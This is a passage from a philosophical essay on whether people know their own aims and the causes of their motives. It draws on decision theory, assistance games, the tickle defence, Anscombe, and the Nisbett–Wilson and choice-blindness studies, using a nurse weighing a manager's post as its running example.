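Here *a* is an option, each *uᵢ* is a utility function the agent might have, and *P(uᵢ)* is the probability the agent assigns to having it.

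Suppose the nurse were less sure of what she wants and had two offers. Option A is the manager's post, and option B is a specialist post in which she would spend nearly all her time with patients. She thinks there is a 0.6 probability that she really wants authority and a 0.4 probability that she really wants time with patients. She could also wait, standing in as a manager for six months while both offers stay open.

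| Option | Score if she wants authority (0.6) | Score if she wants time with patients (0.4) | Expected utility | Expected utility with the patients scores multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: manager's post | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B: specialist post | 0 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Wait | 8 | 8 | 8 | 36.8 |

On the original scores, waiting is best, even though it is not best on either function. It scores 8 because the nurse expects to learn what she wants and then take the right post, which is worth 10, minus 2 for the delay. If she would learn nothing from six months as a stand-in, she would take the manager's post anyway, and waiting would be worth only 6 − 2 = 4. If she would identify the right post with probability *r*, waiting would be worth 10*r* − 2, so it would beat taking the manager's post now only if *r* were above 0.8.

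The last column shows a difficulty with this method. Multiplying all the scores for time with patients by ten makes B the best option, with 40 against 36.8 for waiting and 6 for A. But a nurse who wanted time with patients would have the same preferences among gambles whether B scored 10 or 100. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a utility function only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, much as a temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Her preferences under each function therefore don't settle how to compare a point on one function with a point on the other. Moving the zero of either function adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't affect which option is best, but changing the units can.

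This problem of a common scale resembles the one economists face when they try to add up the utilities of different people. A simple remedy is to stretch or shrink each function so that its worst available option scores 0 and its best scores 10. The original scores already fit this rule, so the nurse should wait. But suppose a hospice now offers her a post that would score 0 for authority and 100 for time with patients on the original scale. She then has to divide all the scores for time with patients by ten. The manager's post still totals 6, but waiting falls to 5.12, the hospice post totals 4 and the specialist post only 0.4. The hospice's offer has led her to take the manager's post instead of waiting, although she turns the hospice down, and it is hard to see why it should have that effect.

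She might do better by looking for something that matters equally to her under both functions. If she thinks £1,000 a year would be worth the same to her whichever post she really wanted, she can ask how much pay she would give up for each post under each function. But she may also be unsure whether money matters equally to her either way.

Often a rough comparison is enough. If we multiply the patients scores by *k*, the manager's post totals 6, the specialist post totals 4*k* and waiting totals 4.8 + 3.2*k*. Waiting is best whenever *k* is between 0.375 and 6, so the nurse can safely wait if she is confident that neither want is vastly more important than the other. Some steps need no common scale. If a reference from the consultant would help her get either post and had no downside, she should ask for it.

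The averaging method also assumes that one of the functions is hers. If her preferences are still unsettled, as they might be between the surgical ward and the children's ward, there is no fact yet about which she wants, so a probability of 0.6 that she wants one of them can't be right or wrong. She could read it as a forecast of what she will come to want, but the forecast wouldn't show whether she should encourage that want.

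### Serving someone else's objective

An agent may also know its aim only in outline because someone else knows the details. Aquinas says in *Man's Ultimate End* that a man who acts for an end on his own knows that end, but a man who acts at another's command need not. His extreme example is an arrow, which has no knowledge of the target the archer aims it at. A good servant is between the arrow and the archer, because she may not know why her employer wants a carriage, but she can try to find out.

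In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan modeled this position mathematically in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now call such models assistance games. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that describes what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value and learns more by watching what the person does.

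In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips. Without counting what the robot makes, two paperclips are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1. But if she makes two paperclips, the robot will infer that she probably likes them much better than staples and will make 90 more. The total value is 92 × 0.51, or 46.92. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. So she gains by choosing the action that shows the robot what she wants, even though she would make two paperclips if she were working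 alone.

The robot's aim is to get this person what she wants. Like Plato's "good", that description leaves open whether to make paperclips or staples, but the robot can learn from it whose behaviour to watch. An agent can thus use a description that rules out no outcome in advance, if it shows the agent how to find out more.

The model assumes away two of the nurse's difficulties. Because the values of a paperclip and a staple always add up to 1, every possible reward function is on a common scale. The person in the model also knows exactly what she wants, which Katherine did not. If Katherine's behaviour reflected her doubts about having a child, an assistant might treat her hesitation as evidence of a settled wish to wait.

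### The tickle defence

The nurse and the robot both allow for what they don't know about the wants they are serving. In the 1980s, decision theorists debated whether a theory of rational choice could instead assume that agents know their own wants. The debate arose from a conflict between two theories. Causal decision theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, evaluates an act using probabilities that depend on it causally and not merely evidentially. Evidential decision theory also counts what the act is evidence of. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives a formula for each:

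*Evidential: EU(A) = Σᵢ D(Sᵢ & A) × P(Sᵢ | A)*

*Causal: EU(A) = Σᵢ D(Sᵢ & A) × P(Sᵢ)*

*D* is how desirable it would be to do act *A* in state *Sᵢ*. The evidential formula uses the probability of the state given that the agent does *A*, whereas the causal formula assumes that the act doesn't influence the state and uses the state's unconditional probability.

The two theories lead to different choices in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Someone who would enjoy smoking has no causal reason to abstain, because abstaining wouldn't remove the gene. But smoking would be evidence that she has the gene, so according to a simple version of evidential decision theory, she should abstain. Many philosophers think that conclusion is mistaken.

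Ellery Eells argued that evidential decision theory, properly applied, leads to the same choices as causal decision theory. He assumed that a gene like this could lead a rational person to smoke only by affecting her beliefs and desires. If she already knows what those are, she learns nothing more about the gene from her choice.

Suppose that 100 people have the gene and 100 don't, and that 80 of those with the gene crave cigarettes, as do 20 of those without it. Nine in ten people with the craving smoke, as does one in ten of those without it. Of the 100 smokers, 74 have the gene, compared with 26 of the 100 people who abstain. But among people with the craving, 80% have the gene whether they smoke (72 of 90) or abstain (8 of 10). A woman who knows she has the craving already has reason to think she probably has the gene, and abstaining would not make that less likely.

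People call this the "tickle" defence, after a version of another imaginary case, Newcomb's problem. A person can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if she predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, Huttegger calculates, the evidential expected value is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. But suppose the person felt a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million was there. She would already know from the tickle whether the box held the million, so her choice would give her no further evidence. Eells thought that knowledge of one's own beliefs and desires, which he called a "metatickle", could have the same effect.

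The defence requires an agent to know what she wants and how strongly, but not why she wants it. The smoker can recognise her craving without having heard of the gene. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988) lists the main assumptions of such a defence. A rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, desires and deliberation, and she knows that they do. She is also fully aware of those beliefs and desires, or aware enough, perhaps because she has observed her own deliberation.

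Brian Skyrms doubted that deliberation would bring her to that point. In his model, a person facing Newcomb's problem keeps shifting towards whichever choice currently looks better. Her choice becomes weaker evidence about the million as she grows more certain what she will do, and it stops being evidence only when she is completely certain. If she is leaning towards taking one box, she grows more certain of it until the extra $1,000 exactly balances the remaining evidence. The two choices then look equally good, so she stops deliberating, almost but not completely sure that she will take one box.

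Huttegger replies that she has no good reason to stop there, since she could learn more by examining her attitudes. In his model she carries on until her choice gives her no more evidence about the million, and she always ends up taking both boxes. Khan shows that this doesn't reconcile the two theories in every problem. In her example, Tereza can stay in Damascus or pay a small fee to flee to Aleppo, and she knows that Death has probably predicted where she will be. As soon as she favours one city, the other looks safer. Here the result of Huttegger's method can depend on exactly how Tereza's deliberation stops her choice from being evidence about Death's prediction.

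David Lewis objected to the defence on different grounds in 1981. He agreed that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent would never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational. Something other than beliefs and desires may influence such a person's choices, or the person may be one who, in a phrase Huttegger quotes, "cannot quite tell the strengths of his beliefs and desires before he acts".

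The numbers for the smoking case support Lewis. If the woman is 90% sure that she has the craving, the probability that she has the gene is about 79% if she smokes and 50% if she abstains. If she is 99% sure, the probabilities are about 80% and 75%. A small doubt about her own wants is therefore enough to make abstaining evidence against having the gene again, and if she dreads cancer much more than she enjoys cigarettes, she should still abstain according to evidential decision theory.

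Huttegger answers that causal decision theory is also very demanding, because it requires people to judge how outcomes depend causally on what they do. He wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and treats how well actual people can use them as a separate question. He also cites Robert Stalnaker's remark that it is unclear how people could act on beliefs they have no introspective access to. Stalnaker adds that beliefs about one's own beliefs may be unconscious too, so someone can have access to a belief without being able to say what it is.

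But Huttegger accepts that the defence can fail for someone who believes hidden factors influence her choices. He says that such a person does not regard herself as acting with "integrity", meaning choosing purely on the basis of her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. The man who undermines his brother while trying to help him would be in this position if he began to suspect what he was doing. He would have to treat his next interruption partly as evidence about himself.

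Huttegger's reply is reasonable if the aim is to compare two ideal theories, but it doesn't help the woman who is unsure whether she craves cigarettes. Causal decision theory does, though it also requires her to estimate how much she would enjoy smoking. She can average over her guesses, as the nurse did with her two offers, and she should smoke if the average is above zero, since smoking will do her no harm in her world.

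## Why knowing the aim does not reveal the cause of the motive

The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza argues in *Ethics* that people are like the smoker with nearly everything they want, aware of the craving but not of its cause. He takes it as obvious that people are born ignorant of the causes of things and that they all consciously seek their own advantage. He concludes that they think themselves free because they know what they want but never think about what led them to want it. When they ask why somebody did something, he says, they are satisfied once they hear what it was for. Likewise, once the nurse's friend hears that the nurse would get a say over staffing, the friend sees no need to ask what happened three months ago.

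In a letter of October 1674, included in his *Correspondence*, Spinoza imagines a stone that keeps moving after something has pushed it. If the stone could think, and was aware of its effort to keep moving but not of the push, it would believe that it was moving only because it wanted to. Spinoza thought that the freedom people boast of is only this awareness of a desire without knowledge of its cause. A baby thinks it freely wants milk, an angry child thinks he freely wants revenge, and a drunk man thinks he freely says things that he will regret when he is sober.

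Spinoza was arguing against free will, but one can accept what he says about ignorance and still believe that people choose freely. He also overstates this ignorance, since a man who missed lunch knows why he is hungry. But the man knows this because he remembers missing lunch and knows that missing a meal makes people hungry. He could not have learned it from the hunger alone, and he could explain a colleague's hunger in the same way.

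Nobody could know all the causes of a want, because they go back without end. Spinoza describes a stone that falls from a roof and kills a man. The wind blew it down as the man was passing, but one can ask why the wind was blowing and why the man was there, then why the sea had been rough the day before and why a friend had invited him. Spinoza was mocking people who keep asking until the only answer left is the will of God, but the causes of a motive can be traced back in the same way. Perhaps the promotion affected the nurse only because she and her sister had competed since school, and that rivalry had causes too. It is fairer to ask whether she knows the causes that made the difference, such as the promotion itself.

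### What an agent sees in an aim

Questions about what somebody wants a thing for come to an end. Anscombe held that we can keep asking a man what he wants something for, or what is desirable about it, until he gives a desirability characterisation, after which it makes no sense to ask "What for?" again. The nurse might explain that she wants a say over staffing because it would make her patients safer. Her friend may doubt that it would, but would hardly ask what she wants safe patients for.

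Anscombe's best-known example is a man who says he wants a saucer of mud and, when asked what for, says he just wants it. Lenman (2005), in *The Saucer of Mud, the Kudzu Vine and the Uxorious Cheetah*, explains that for Anscombe this use of "want" would "deprive the word of sense", since we would not know what having the mud amounted to for him. *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her requirement that a man see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". It has to be a real kind of good, but he may be wrong to think that the thing has it. If he wanted the mud to soothe a burn, we would understand him even if mud does nothing for burns.

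Lenman thinks that the example of wanting a saucer of mud misleads because it names a thing rather than a state of affairs. If someone says "I want a steak", we know that he wants to eat it, because that is what people usually do with steaks. A saucer of mud has no usual use. But if the man says that he wants somebody to bring him one and place it in his hands, we know exactly what he wants, even if we find it baffling that he wants it, as we would if he asked for the most uncomfortable seat on a plane.

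This objection seems right, and it distinguishes knowing one's aim from knowing what is good about it. The man with the mud knows his aim, because he could tell when he had achieved it, but he cannot say what is good about it. Most people, like the nurse, can say both. Lenman suggests that desirability characterisations grow out of people's stable habits of wanting and liking, whereas Anscombe thinks that wanting already depends on seeing some good. They could agree that someone who gives such a characterisation has described the thing's appeal, but neither view implies that she knows what made it appeal to her.

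### Motives and mental causes

Anscombe also distinguished several kinds of explanation that people give for an action. An intention may concern what the agent is trying to bring about, such as getting the post. A motive can instead refer to something in the past, as when a man says "I killed him because he killed my brother", or present the action in a certain light, as when someone acts out of friendship. She distinguished all of these from what she called a mental cause. A person who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is giving a mental cause, and he had no aim in knocking it off.

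Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, describes a mental cause as, roughly, something in a person's stream of consciousness that leads her to act. It can be a state she is aware of, such as an urge, or an event she perceives, such as a knock at the door. In his example, a mental image of a book reminds someone that she left it at home, and she turns back. The image made her turn back but was not her reason for doing so, which was presumably that she needed the book.

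For Anscombe, revenge differs from a mental cause because it involves ideas of good and harm. The brother's death counts as a motive only because the killer sees it as a harm to repay. She admitted that the distinction is not always sharp. When a man says "I put it down because he told me to", the order could be his reason or could simply have made him react without thinking.

The sister's promotion does not fit any of these categories. It would be a backward-looking motive if the nurse were applying to get even for a slight connected with it. It would be a mental cause if she had felt a pang at the news and gone straight to the job advertisements. But she does not connect the promotion with her application. Anscombe's mental causes are those the agent knows without observing herself, as a person who jumps at a bang knows what made her jump. Many causes of motives are not known in this way,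 so "cause" must have a wider meaning here than Anscombe's "mental cause".

Her examples still usefully correct Spinoza by showing that people sometimes know at once what moved them, even when it gave them no reason to act. In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle discusses her example of someone who signs a petition partly out of admiration for the man promoting it. The signer knows that her admiration is not a ground for signing, but also that it was among her strongest influences. She could easily have missed that influence, though. Speaks points out that a self-deceived person has false beliefs about why he acts, and he sees no way to reconcile this with the idea that anyone who acts intentionally knows why without observation.

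### Why planning can do without the cause

Suppose a hospital offers the nurse a post as deputy manager, with a lower title but full control of staffing. To decide whether this is a good substitute for managing a ward, she has to know what she sees in managing one. The deputy's post may be as good if she wants a say over staffing, but not if she wants the title. Knowing this also helps her decide how much to give up for her aim and when to stop looking.

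Knowing that she began to want the post after her sister's promotion does not help the nurse choose the means to her aim. A second nurse could be in the same circumstances and want the same post for the same reasons, but have started wanting it after reading a magazine article. The same plan would work for both. Both need a referee by Friday, and both should take the deputy's post if they only want control of staffing.

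An agent can find means to an end without seeing any good in it. A man who wants a saucer of mud for no further reason can fetch a saucer, some soil and a jug of water. He has trouble only when he must compare alternatives, such as whether a bowl will do if all the saucers are dirty, or whether the mud is worth getting his shoes wet. He may have a brute preference about each, but he has no basis for working out the answers. Someone who wants mud for a burn can see that a bowl will do and that cold water might be better.

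Knowing a cause can help with a different kind of planning. A man who knows that hunger makes him buy too much may eat before he goes shopping. The nurse, knowing about the promotion, might predict that she will want the post less once the news is old. Both treat their own wants as facts to plan around, and they learn the causes of those wants in the same way they learn other facts. Whether they should then change their aims is a separate question.

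So an agent's reasoning can be flawless without including anything about where her aim came from. She could still know this in some other way, and psychologists have tried to find out whether people do.

### The identical stockings

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson published an influential paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In their most famous study, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings. When asked directly whether position could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it.

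Nisbett and Wilson found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. They weren't sure why position mattered. People may have looked along the table from left to right and put off choosing until they had seen the later items, as shoppers often do.

These people were right about their aim, which was to pick the best pair. As a group they were wrong about a cause, since position plainly influenced many of them. It is harder to say whether they were wrong about their reasons. The pair on the right did not have a finer weave than the others, but people can act on false beliefs, as Othello did. So a woman who said she chose the pair for its weave might have been telling the truth about her reason.

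Other studies in the article changed one part of a situation and then asked people about its influence:

| What Nisbett and Wilson changed | What effect it had | What people said |
|---|---|---|
| People first memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon", then named a detergent | Target answers such as "Tide" rose from 10% to 20%, on average over eight words | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs at first, and about a third did when asked about them |
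| A teacher in a filmed interview was warm or cold | People found his looks, mannerisms and accent more attractive when he was warm | Those who saw the cold version said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him |
| An extract from a novel included or left out a description of a baby's messy crib | No detectable effect on emotional impact | 86% of those who read the description said that it increased the impact |
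| A power saw made a noise outside during a film | No detectable effect on ratings of the film | 55% said that the noise had lowered at least one rating |

These errors concern causes. The novel's readers knew how moved they were, and the people watching the teacher knew they disliked him. Some of those watching may also have been wrong about their reasons, if they thought they disliked him for his accent when it was really for his coldness.

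The studies are better at showing that a group was influenced than at showing which individuals were. On average, about 10% of people gave a target word without having memorised the related pair, and about 20% did so after memorising it. So about half the people who gave a target word after memorising the pair would probably have given it anyway. Any of them who said the pair had made no difference may well have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some other influence may often have mattered more than the one they were studying, and that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

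The studies also do not show how often people are wrong in everyday life. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to make mistakes. But they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than people's reports about what had influenced them.

### Explanations anyone could give

Nisbett and Wilson explain these errors by saying that people judge what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, using ideas from their culture or experience, rather than consulting a memory of what went on in them. For example, a man asked why he enjoyed a party might say that he liked the people there. He may have got this from the general idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests, after quickly checking that nobody he strongly disliked was there.

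As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson point out that outsiders make the same mistakes as participants. Bibb Latané and John Darley had shown that people are less likely to help someone in distress when others are present. Participants insisted that the presence of others had not affected them. Latané and Darley then described the experiments to other people, who also thought that the presence of others would make no difference. If the participants had known what influenced them, they should have been more accurate than people who had only been given a description.

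The nurse's explanation fits this account well. She says that years under bad managers made her want to be a manager, and her friend would probably have guessed the same. Bad bosses are a familiar explanation for wanting to be the boss, but few people would think of a sister's promotion unless they already knew about the rivalry.

If a person gives the same reason for a choice that an outsider would guess, this is weak evidence that the person is guessing too. Most people prefer fine stockings to coarse ones, so an outsider could guess that a woman chose a pair for its weave, and the woman could say the same because it was true. To show that she was only guessing, it would help to find a case where she and the outsider both gave the expected answer but her real reason was unusual.

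People can also give a correct explanation by luck. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold both at once. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them later mentioned his hint. But Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord, and all of them credited it and denied that the swinging cord had helped. So some of those who named the right hint may have named it only because it was the one likely hint they could remember.

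### Wilson's concession

Wilson later accepted that the 1977 argument had gone too far. In a 2002 book that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that people have privileged access to the actual causes of their responses when the "conscious self" causes them, and that the original argument "was wrong about such cases". The encyclopedia adds that the studies concern the unconscious sources of decisions and provide no evidence about people's access to their current states of mind.

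An example from the same book, which Hubacher Haerle quotes at length, shows that this concession does little to narrow the gap between knowing an aim and knowing its cause. A customer who usually has a burger orders a chicken sandwich, and explains that she felt like one and that it's a little healthier. She had these thoughts just before ordering, so they seem to have caused the order. But suppose that earlier in the day she met someone very overweight, which made her think about her own weight without her realising it. Then she knows that her aim is a lighter lunch and what she sees in it, but she doesn't know what made it appeal to her today. The nurse is in the same position, with the post in place of the sandwich and the promotion in place of the meeting.

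Hubacher Haerle thinks that the customer knows her motive. People who deny this, he argues, assume that every action has "one true motive", so that once we find a hidden cause, the reason the person gave must be false. But actions have many causes. He offers two ways to understand the stockings:

1. Position and the look of the stockings both contributed to the choice.
2. Position made one pair look better, and the person chose it because it looked better.

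On either reading, a person who says "I chose this pair because it looked the nicest" could be right about a cause of her choice without knowing that position played a part. Hubacher Haerle claims only that the studies fit this account as well as they fit the sceptical reading, on which people made up the reason afterwards.

Researchers could help decide between these readings by asking people to rate the weave of each pair as they handled it, before anyone had mentioned choosing. If the pairs people handled later got higher ratings, position would be affecting how the stockings looked to them. If all four pairs got the same ratings and people still chose the one on the right, it would be much more likely that they had invented the reason. Rating the stockings might change how people chose, so the researchers would also have to check that the position effect was still there.

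Hubacher Haerle considers a stricter requirement, that knowing one's motive means knowing a cause that mattered a good deal. He admits that this would help the sceptic, because position predicts people's choices much better than their stated reasons do. He doubts the requirement, and adds that people outside the laboratory can take their time, talk to friends or keep a diary. Such methods may well work, but most involve gathering evidence. A friend who notices that the nurse's interest began in the spring is using the same evidence the nurse would have to use.

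*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misunderstood what the stockings study tested. It distinguishes the process of deciding from its psychological causes, and holds that people should expect to learn only about the process through introspection. On this view, a woman who doesn't know that the stockings' position influenced her choice has not failed at introspection, just as someone who can't tell how she got a bruise has not failed to see it. This is a good reason not to treat ignorance of a cause as ignorance of one's own thinking, but it does not show that people describe their thinking correctly. The people in the study had to describe theirs from memory, after announcing their choice.

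### Choice blindness

More recent experiments raise doubts about reasons as well as causes. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sat across a table and held up two photographs of young women, which a separate group had judged equally attractive, according to Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion*. On some trials, after the participant picked one, the experimenter used a magician's trick to hand over the other photograph and then asked why the participant had chosen it.

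The experiment had 120 participants, all college students. UCF's online textbook *Thinking and Intelligence* reports that they noticed only 13% of the switches immediately. They mentioned suspicions about roughly another 10% after explaining why they preferred the face in their hand. They said nothing about noticing the remaining switches, more than three quarters of the total. Their explanations for preferring faces they had rejected were as detailed, confident and emotionally engaged as those for faces they had chosen. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the switch but were afraid to say so.

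As with the stockings, nobody was wrong about the aim, which was to pick the more attractive face. But this time some people must have been wrong about their reasons. If a man picks a woman without earrings, is handed the photograph of a woman with them, and says he chose her for her earrings, he is clearly confabulating, because the earrings cannot have been his reason. Other explanations of a switched photograph could still be true, since both women might have had the kind smile he was looking for. The experiment didn't test what people know about the causes of their preferences, because nobody knew why one face had appealed to them more than the other.

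The man also made a simpler mistake about which photograph he had chosen. If he had known which one it was, he would not have mentioned the earrings. When asked to explain the choice he thought he had made, he looked at the photograph in his hand and described what was attractive about the face. Keeling's view that people feel obliged to explain their attitudes would explain why he was ready to answer.

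Hubacher Haerle cites replications of the effect from 2014 and 2022. Hall and Johansson's group has also reported choice blindness for the taste of jam, the smell of tea and answers to a survey about moral questions. *'This Is the Person You Selected'* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) reports five experiments on eyewitnesses. People watched four films of staged crimes, made choices about faces, and then sometimes had to explain a choice they had not made. Johansson (2013) found that, in later choices after a switch, people often preferred the face they had originally rejected. A false explanation can thus help create the preference it describes.

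Hubacher Haerle doubts that these results tell us much about everyday choices, because people rarely have their choices secretly swapped. This is a fair point, and there is another reason to doubt that the results apply to aims. A participant picks a face in a few seconds and has no use for it afterwards, but the nurse uses her aim for weeks as she asks for references, reads about hospitals and works out train times. If the hospital sent her a contract to train as a paramedic, she would notice, because it would not fit any of her plans. Choice blindness is therefore better evidence about passing preferences than about aims that people make plans to achieve.

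### How people weigh their options

Other recent work has found that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson suggested. In *Introspective Access to Value-Based Multi-Attribute Choice Processes*, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025) found that people choosing between options that differ in several respects can report fairly accurately how they weigh those respects.

Reports like these are easier to check than an explanation of one choice. Suppose a man chooses between many pairs of flats that differ in rent, light and distance from his work. If he regularly pays up to £60 a month more to save ten minutes' travel, but never pays more for a lighter flat, then travel matters to him and light doesn't. We can then ask him how much each matters. He is nearly right if he says that ten minutes is worth about £70 a month, but he is wrong about his reasons if he says that he mainly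 looks for light.

This kind of test also makes it harder for people to succeed by repeating common opinions. Another man might care about light and not mind a long journey. If both men describe themselves correctly, they can't both be relying on a general theory about what people want in a flat. But they might have noticed a pattern in their own choices, and would then know their reasons the way an attentive friend could. To rule this out, researchers would need to compare each man's report with one from someone who had watched him choose.

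The results conflict less than they seem to. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to identify the real influence correctly when it was plausible. Rent and travel are plausible influences on the choice of a flat, and people consider them as they choose, but hardly anyone choosing a pair of stockings considers its position on the table. People may therefore be fairly good at reporting the features they weigh and still miss an influence they never considered.

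Even a perfect report of this kind would leave the causes of the man's motives unknown. He could know that he would pay £60 to save ten minutes' travel and have no idea why travel matters so much to him. Perhaps his father had a long journey to work and was never home for supper, or perhaps the man gets carsick. He would make the same choices between flats in either case.

### From a cause to a hidden aim

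People who discover the hidden cause of a motive can mistake it for the motive's aim. For example, parents who cared for their children left more surviving descendants than parents who didn't, and the descendants tended to inherit the disposition to care. The spread of genes therefore helps to explain why parents love their children. But it doesn't follow that parents love their children in order to spread their genes, since people loved their children for many thousands of years before anyone had heard of a gene.

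Parents' behavior also counts against the idea that they aim to spread their genes. Many couples who could afford a third child use contraception after their second, and others adopt. If a mother learned that the hospital had switched her baby with another ten years ago, she would probably be distressed, but she would be unlikely to think she had wasted her time raising the child. A man who aimed to spread his genes would be eager to donate sperm to every clinic that would take it, but few fathers are interested in doing so.

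The case is harder if parents respond to signs of kinship. Suppose a father spends more time with the son who looks like him. He might be trying to favour his own genes, or he might just feel warmer towards a familiar face, a tendency that could have evolved because resemblance is usually a sign of kinship. We could find out by seeing how he responds to a DNA test showing that only the other boy is his. If he still prefers the boy who looks like him, he is responding to the resemblance. If he starts to favour the other boy, kinship itself matters to him.

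Some writers think hidden, self-serving motives are very common. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that natural selection can favour self-deception, because people who are unaware of their selfish motives are less likely to give them away. Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson apply this idea to everyday life in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018). On their account, people give to charity partly to look generous and go to school partly to impress employers, and they hide these motives from themselves because it is easier to seem unselfish when they believe they are. Robert Kurzban similarly argues that people's explanations of their own conduct serve to protect their reputations.

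Hubacher Haerle rejects the worry that explanations meant to make people look good are never reliable, though he agrees that people's wish to think well of themselves distorts their view of their motives. A person who wants to look good can still tell the truth when it is flattering, and has some reason to do so if friends can check. But the wish to look good should lead people to overlook embarrassing motives more often than flattering ones.

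The studies of the stockings, the detergent and the messy crib are poor evidence for hidden selfish aims. Nobody's reputation depends on whether she chose stockings for their weave or their position, so the participants had little reason to deceive themselves, and the same is true of the other two. These studies show that people can be wrong about causes when they have almost nothing to hide, which suggests that many errors are simply wrong guesses.

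The case for hidden motives can't rest on evolution alone. Even if generosity evolved because generous people gained allies, a donor might still want only to help, just as a parent wants only the child to do well. Simler and Hanson therefore also appeal to how people behave. They argue, for example, that donors seldom look into how much good their money does, and that people give more when others can see them.

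The effect of being seen is open to more than one explanation. Imagine a man who gives to a hospital every year at a dinner, after which the hospital puts the donors' names on a board. He says that he wants to help the patients. The dinner might simply remind him of the patients and make helping them seem more worthwhile. In that case it would be a cause of his motive, as the promotion was of the nurse's. Or he might be after the recognition. The two explanations lead us to expect different things when circumstances change:

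| What changes | If the dinner only makes him want to help | If he is also after recognition |
|---|---|---|
| After he has promised his gift, the hospital gives up the board | His interest in giving stays the same | His interest falls |
| He learns that an anonymous fund would help more patients | He is willing to switch | He prefers the hospital |
| Nobody reads the board | He doesn't mind | He finds another way to let people know |
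| His friends begin to think badly of people who give to the hospital | He still wants to give, perhaps in private | He stops, or gives to something they admire |

No single result would settle whether he has a hidden aim. He might refuse to switch to the anonymous fund because he trusts the hospital, or give privately to avoid an argument. The case for a hidden aim is stronger if he keeps finding new ways to be recognised as the old ones fail, especially if he passes up chances to help more patients to do so. A reminder alone would not explain why he kept adjusting his conduct to gain recognition.

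He may also have both aims. Suppose he would give £500 with the board and £300 without it at an otherwise identical dinner. Then he told the truth when he said he wanted to help the patients, but he left out an aim that was worth another £200 to him.

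## What learning the cause of a motive does to the aim

Suppose the nurse's friend points out that the nurse first looked at job advertisements in the week after her sister's promotion. The nurse remembers how sour she felt at the family lunch and accepts that envy made the post attractive to her. She has an interview on Thursday. Her want could now go one of four ways:

1. **It fades.** Running a ward looks like paperwork again, and she withdraws.
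2. **It survives and she endorses it.** She is a little embarrassed, but a say over staffing still seems worth having, so she goes to the interview.
3. **It survives but feels alien.** She keeps daydreaming about the post and wishes she could stop.
4. **She finds that she was after something else all along.** She wanted to outrank her sister, and the ward was a way of doing it.

Only discovering that she wanted to outrank her sister would show that she had been wrong about her aim. If she stops wanting the post, her aim has changed, but she was still right in April when she said she was after it.

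She might withdraw either because the want had faded or because she had uncovered a hidden aim. To tell which, it helps to ask about substitutes, as with the donor at the hospital dinner. One substitute would be an award that would have impressed her family more than the promotion did but given her no ward to run. Asking whether she would have lost interest if her sister had resigned wouldn't help, since she can't feel envy without someone to envy.

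*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Roger Crisp's example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and think they want it for its taste. If they learn about the advertisements, some may find they have good reasons to want ice cream anyway. Others may reject the desire and be left with an unwanted craving, but both groups were right that they wanted ice cream.

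In another of Crisp's examples, a woman says she buys a brand of cosmetics to look good, but she really buys it because advertisers have linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure. She may have been wrong about her aim if she would have been just as happy to spend the money on a canoeing trip.

Several philosophers have proposed tests that use a want's origins to help decide whether it is rational, or whether it is really the person's own. None of these tests was designed to show whether the person knew what she wanted.

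### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

As *Irrational Desires* (Hubin, 1991) describes Richard Brandt's test, a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after repeatedly picturing the relevant facts, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. Brandt called this "cognitive psychotherapy". A desire for children, for example, would be irrational if it would not survive vivid thoughts of dirty nappies and sleepless nights. Brandt believed the test could settle practical questions. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) retells his example of a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

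The nurse would have to picture the budget meetings, the complaints and a Sunday morning with two staff off sick, as well as the safer ward she hopes to run. She would also have to picture the family lunch. If the budget meetings put her off, she has learned something about the job. But if only the thought of her own envy puts her off, the job is as good as it was before.

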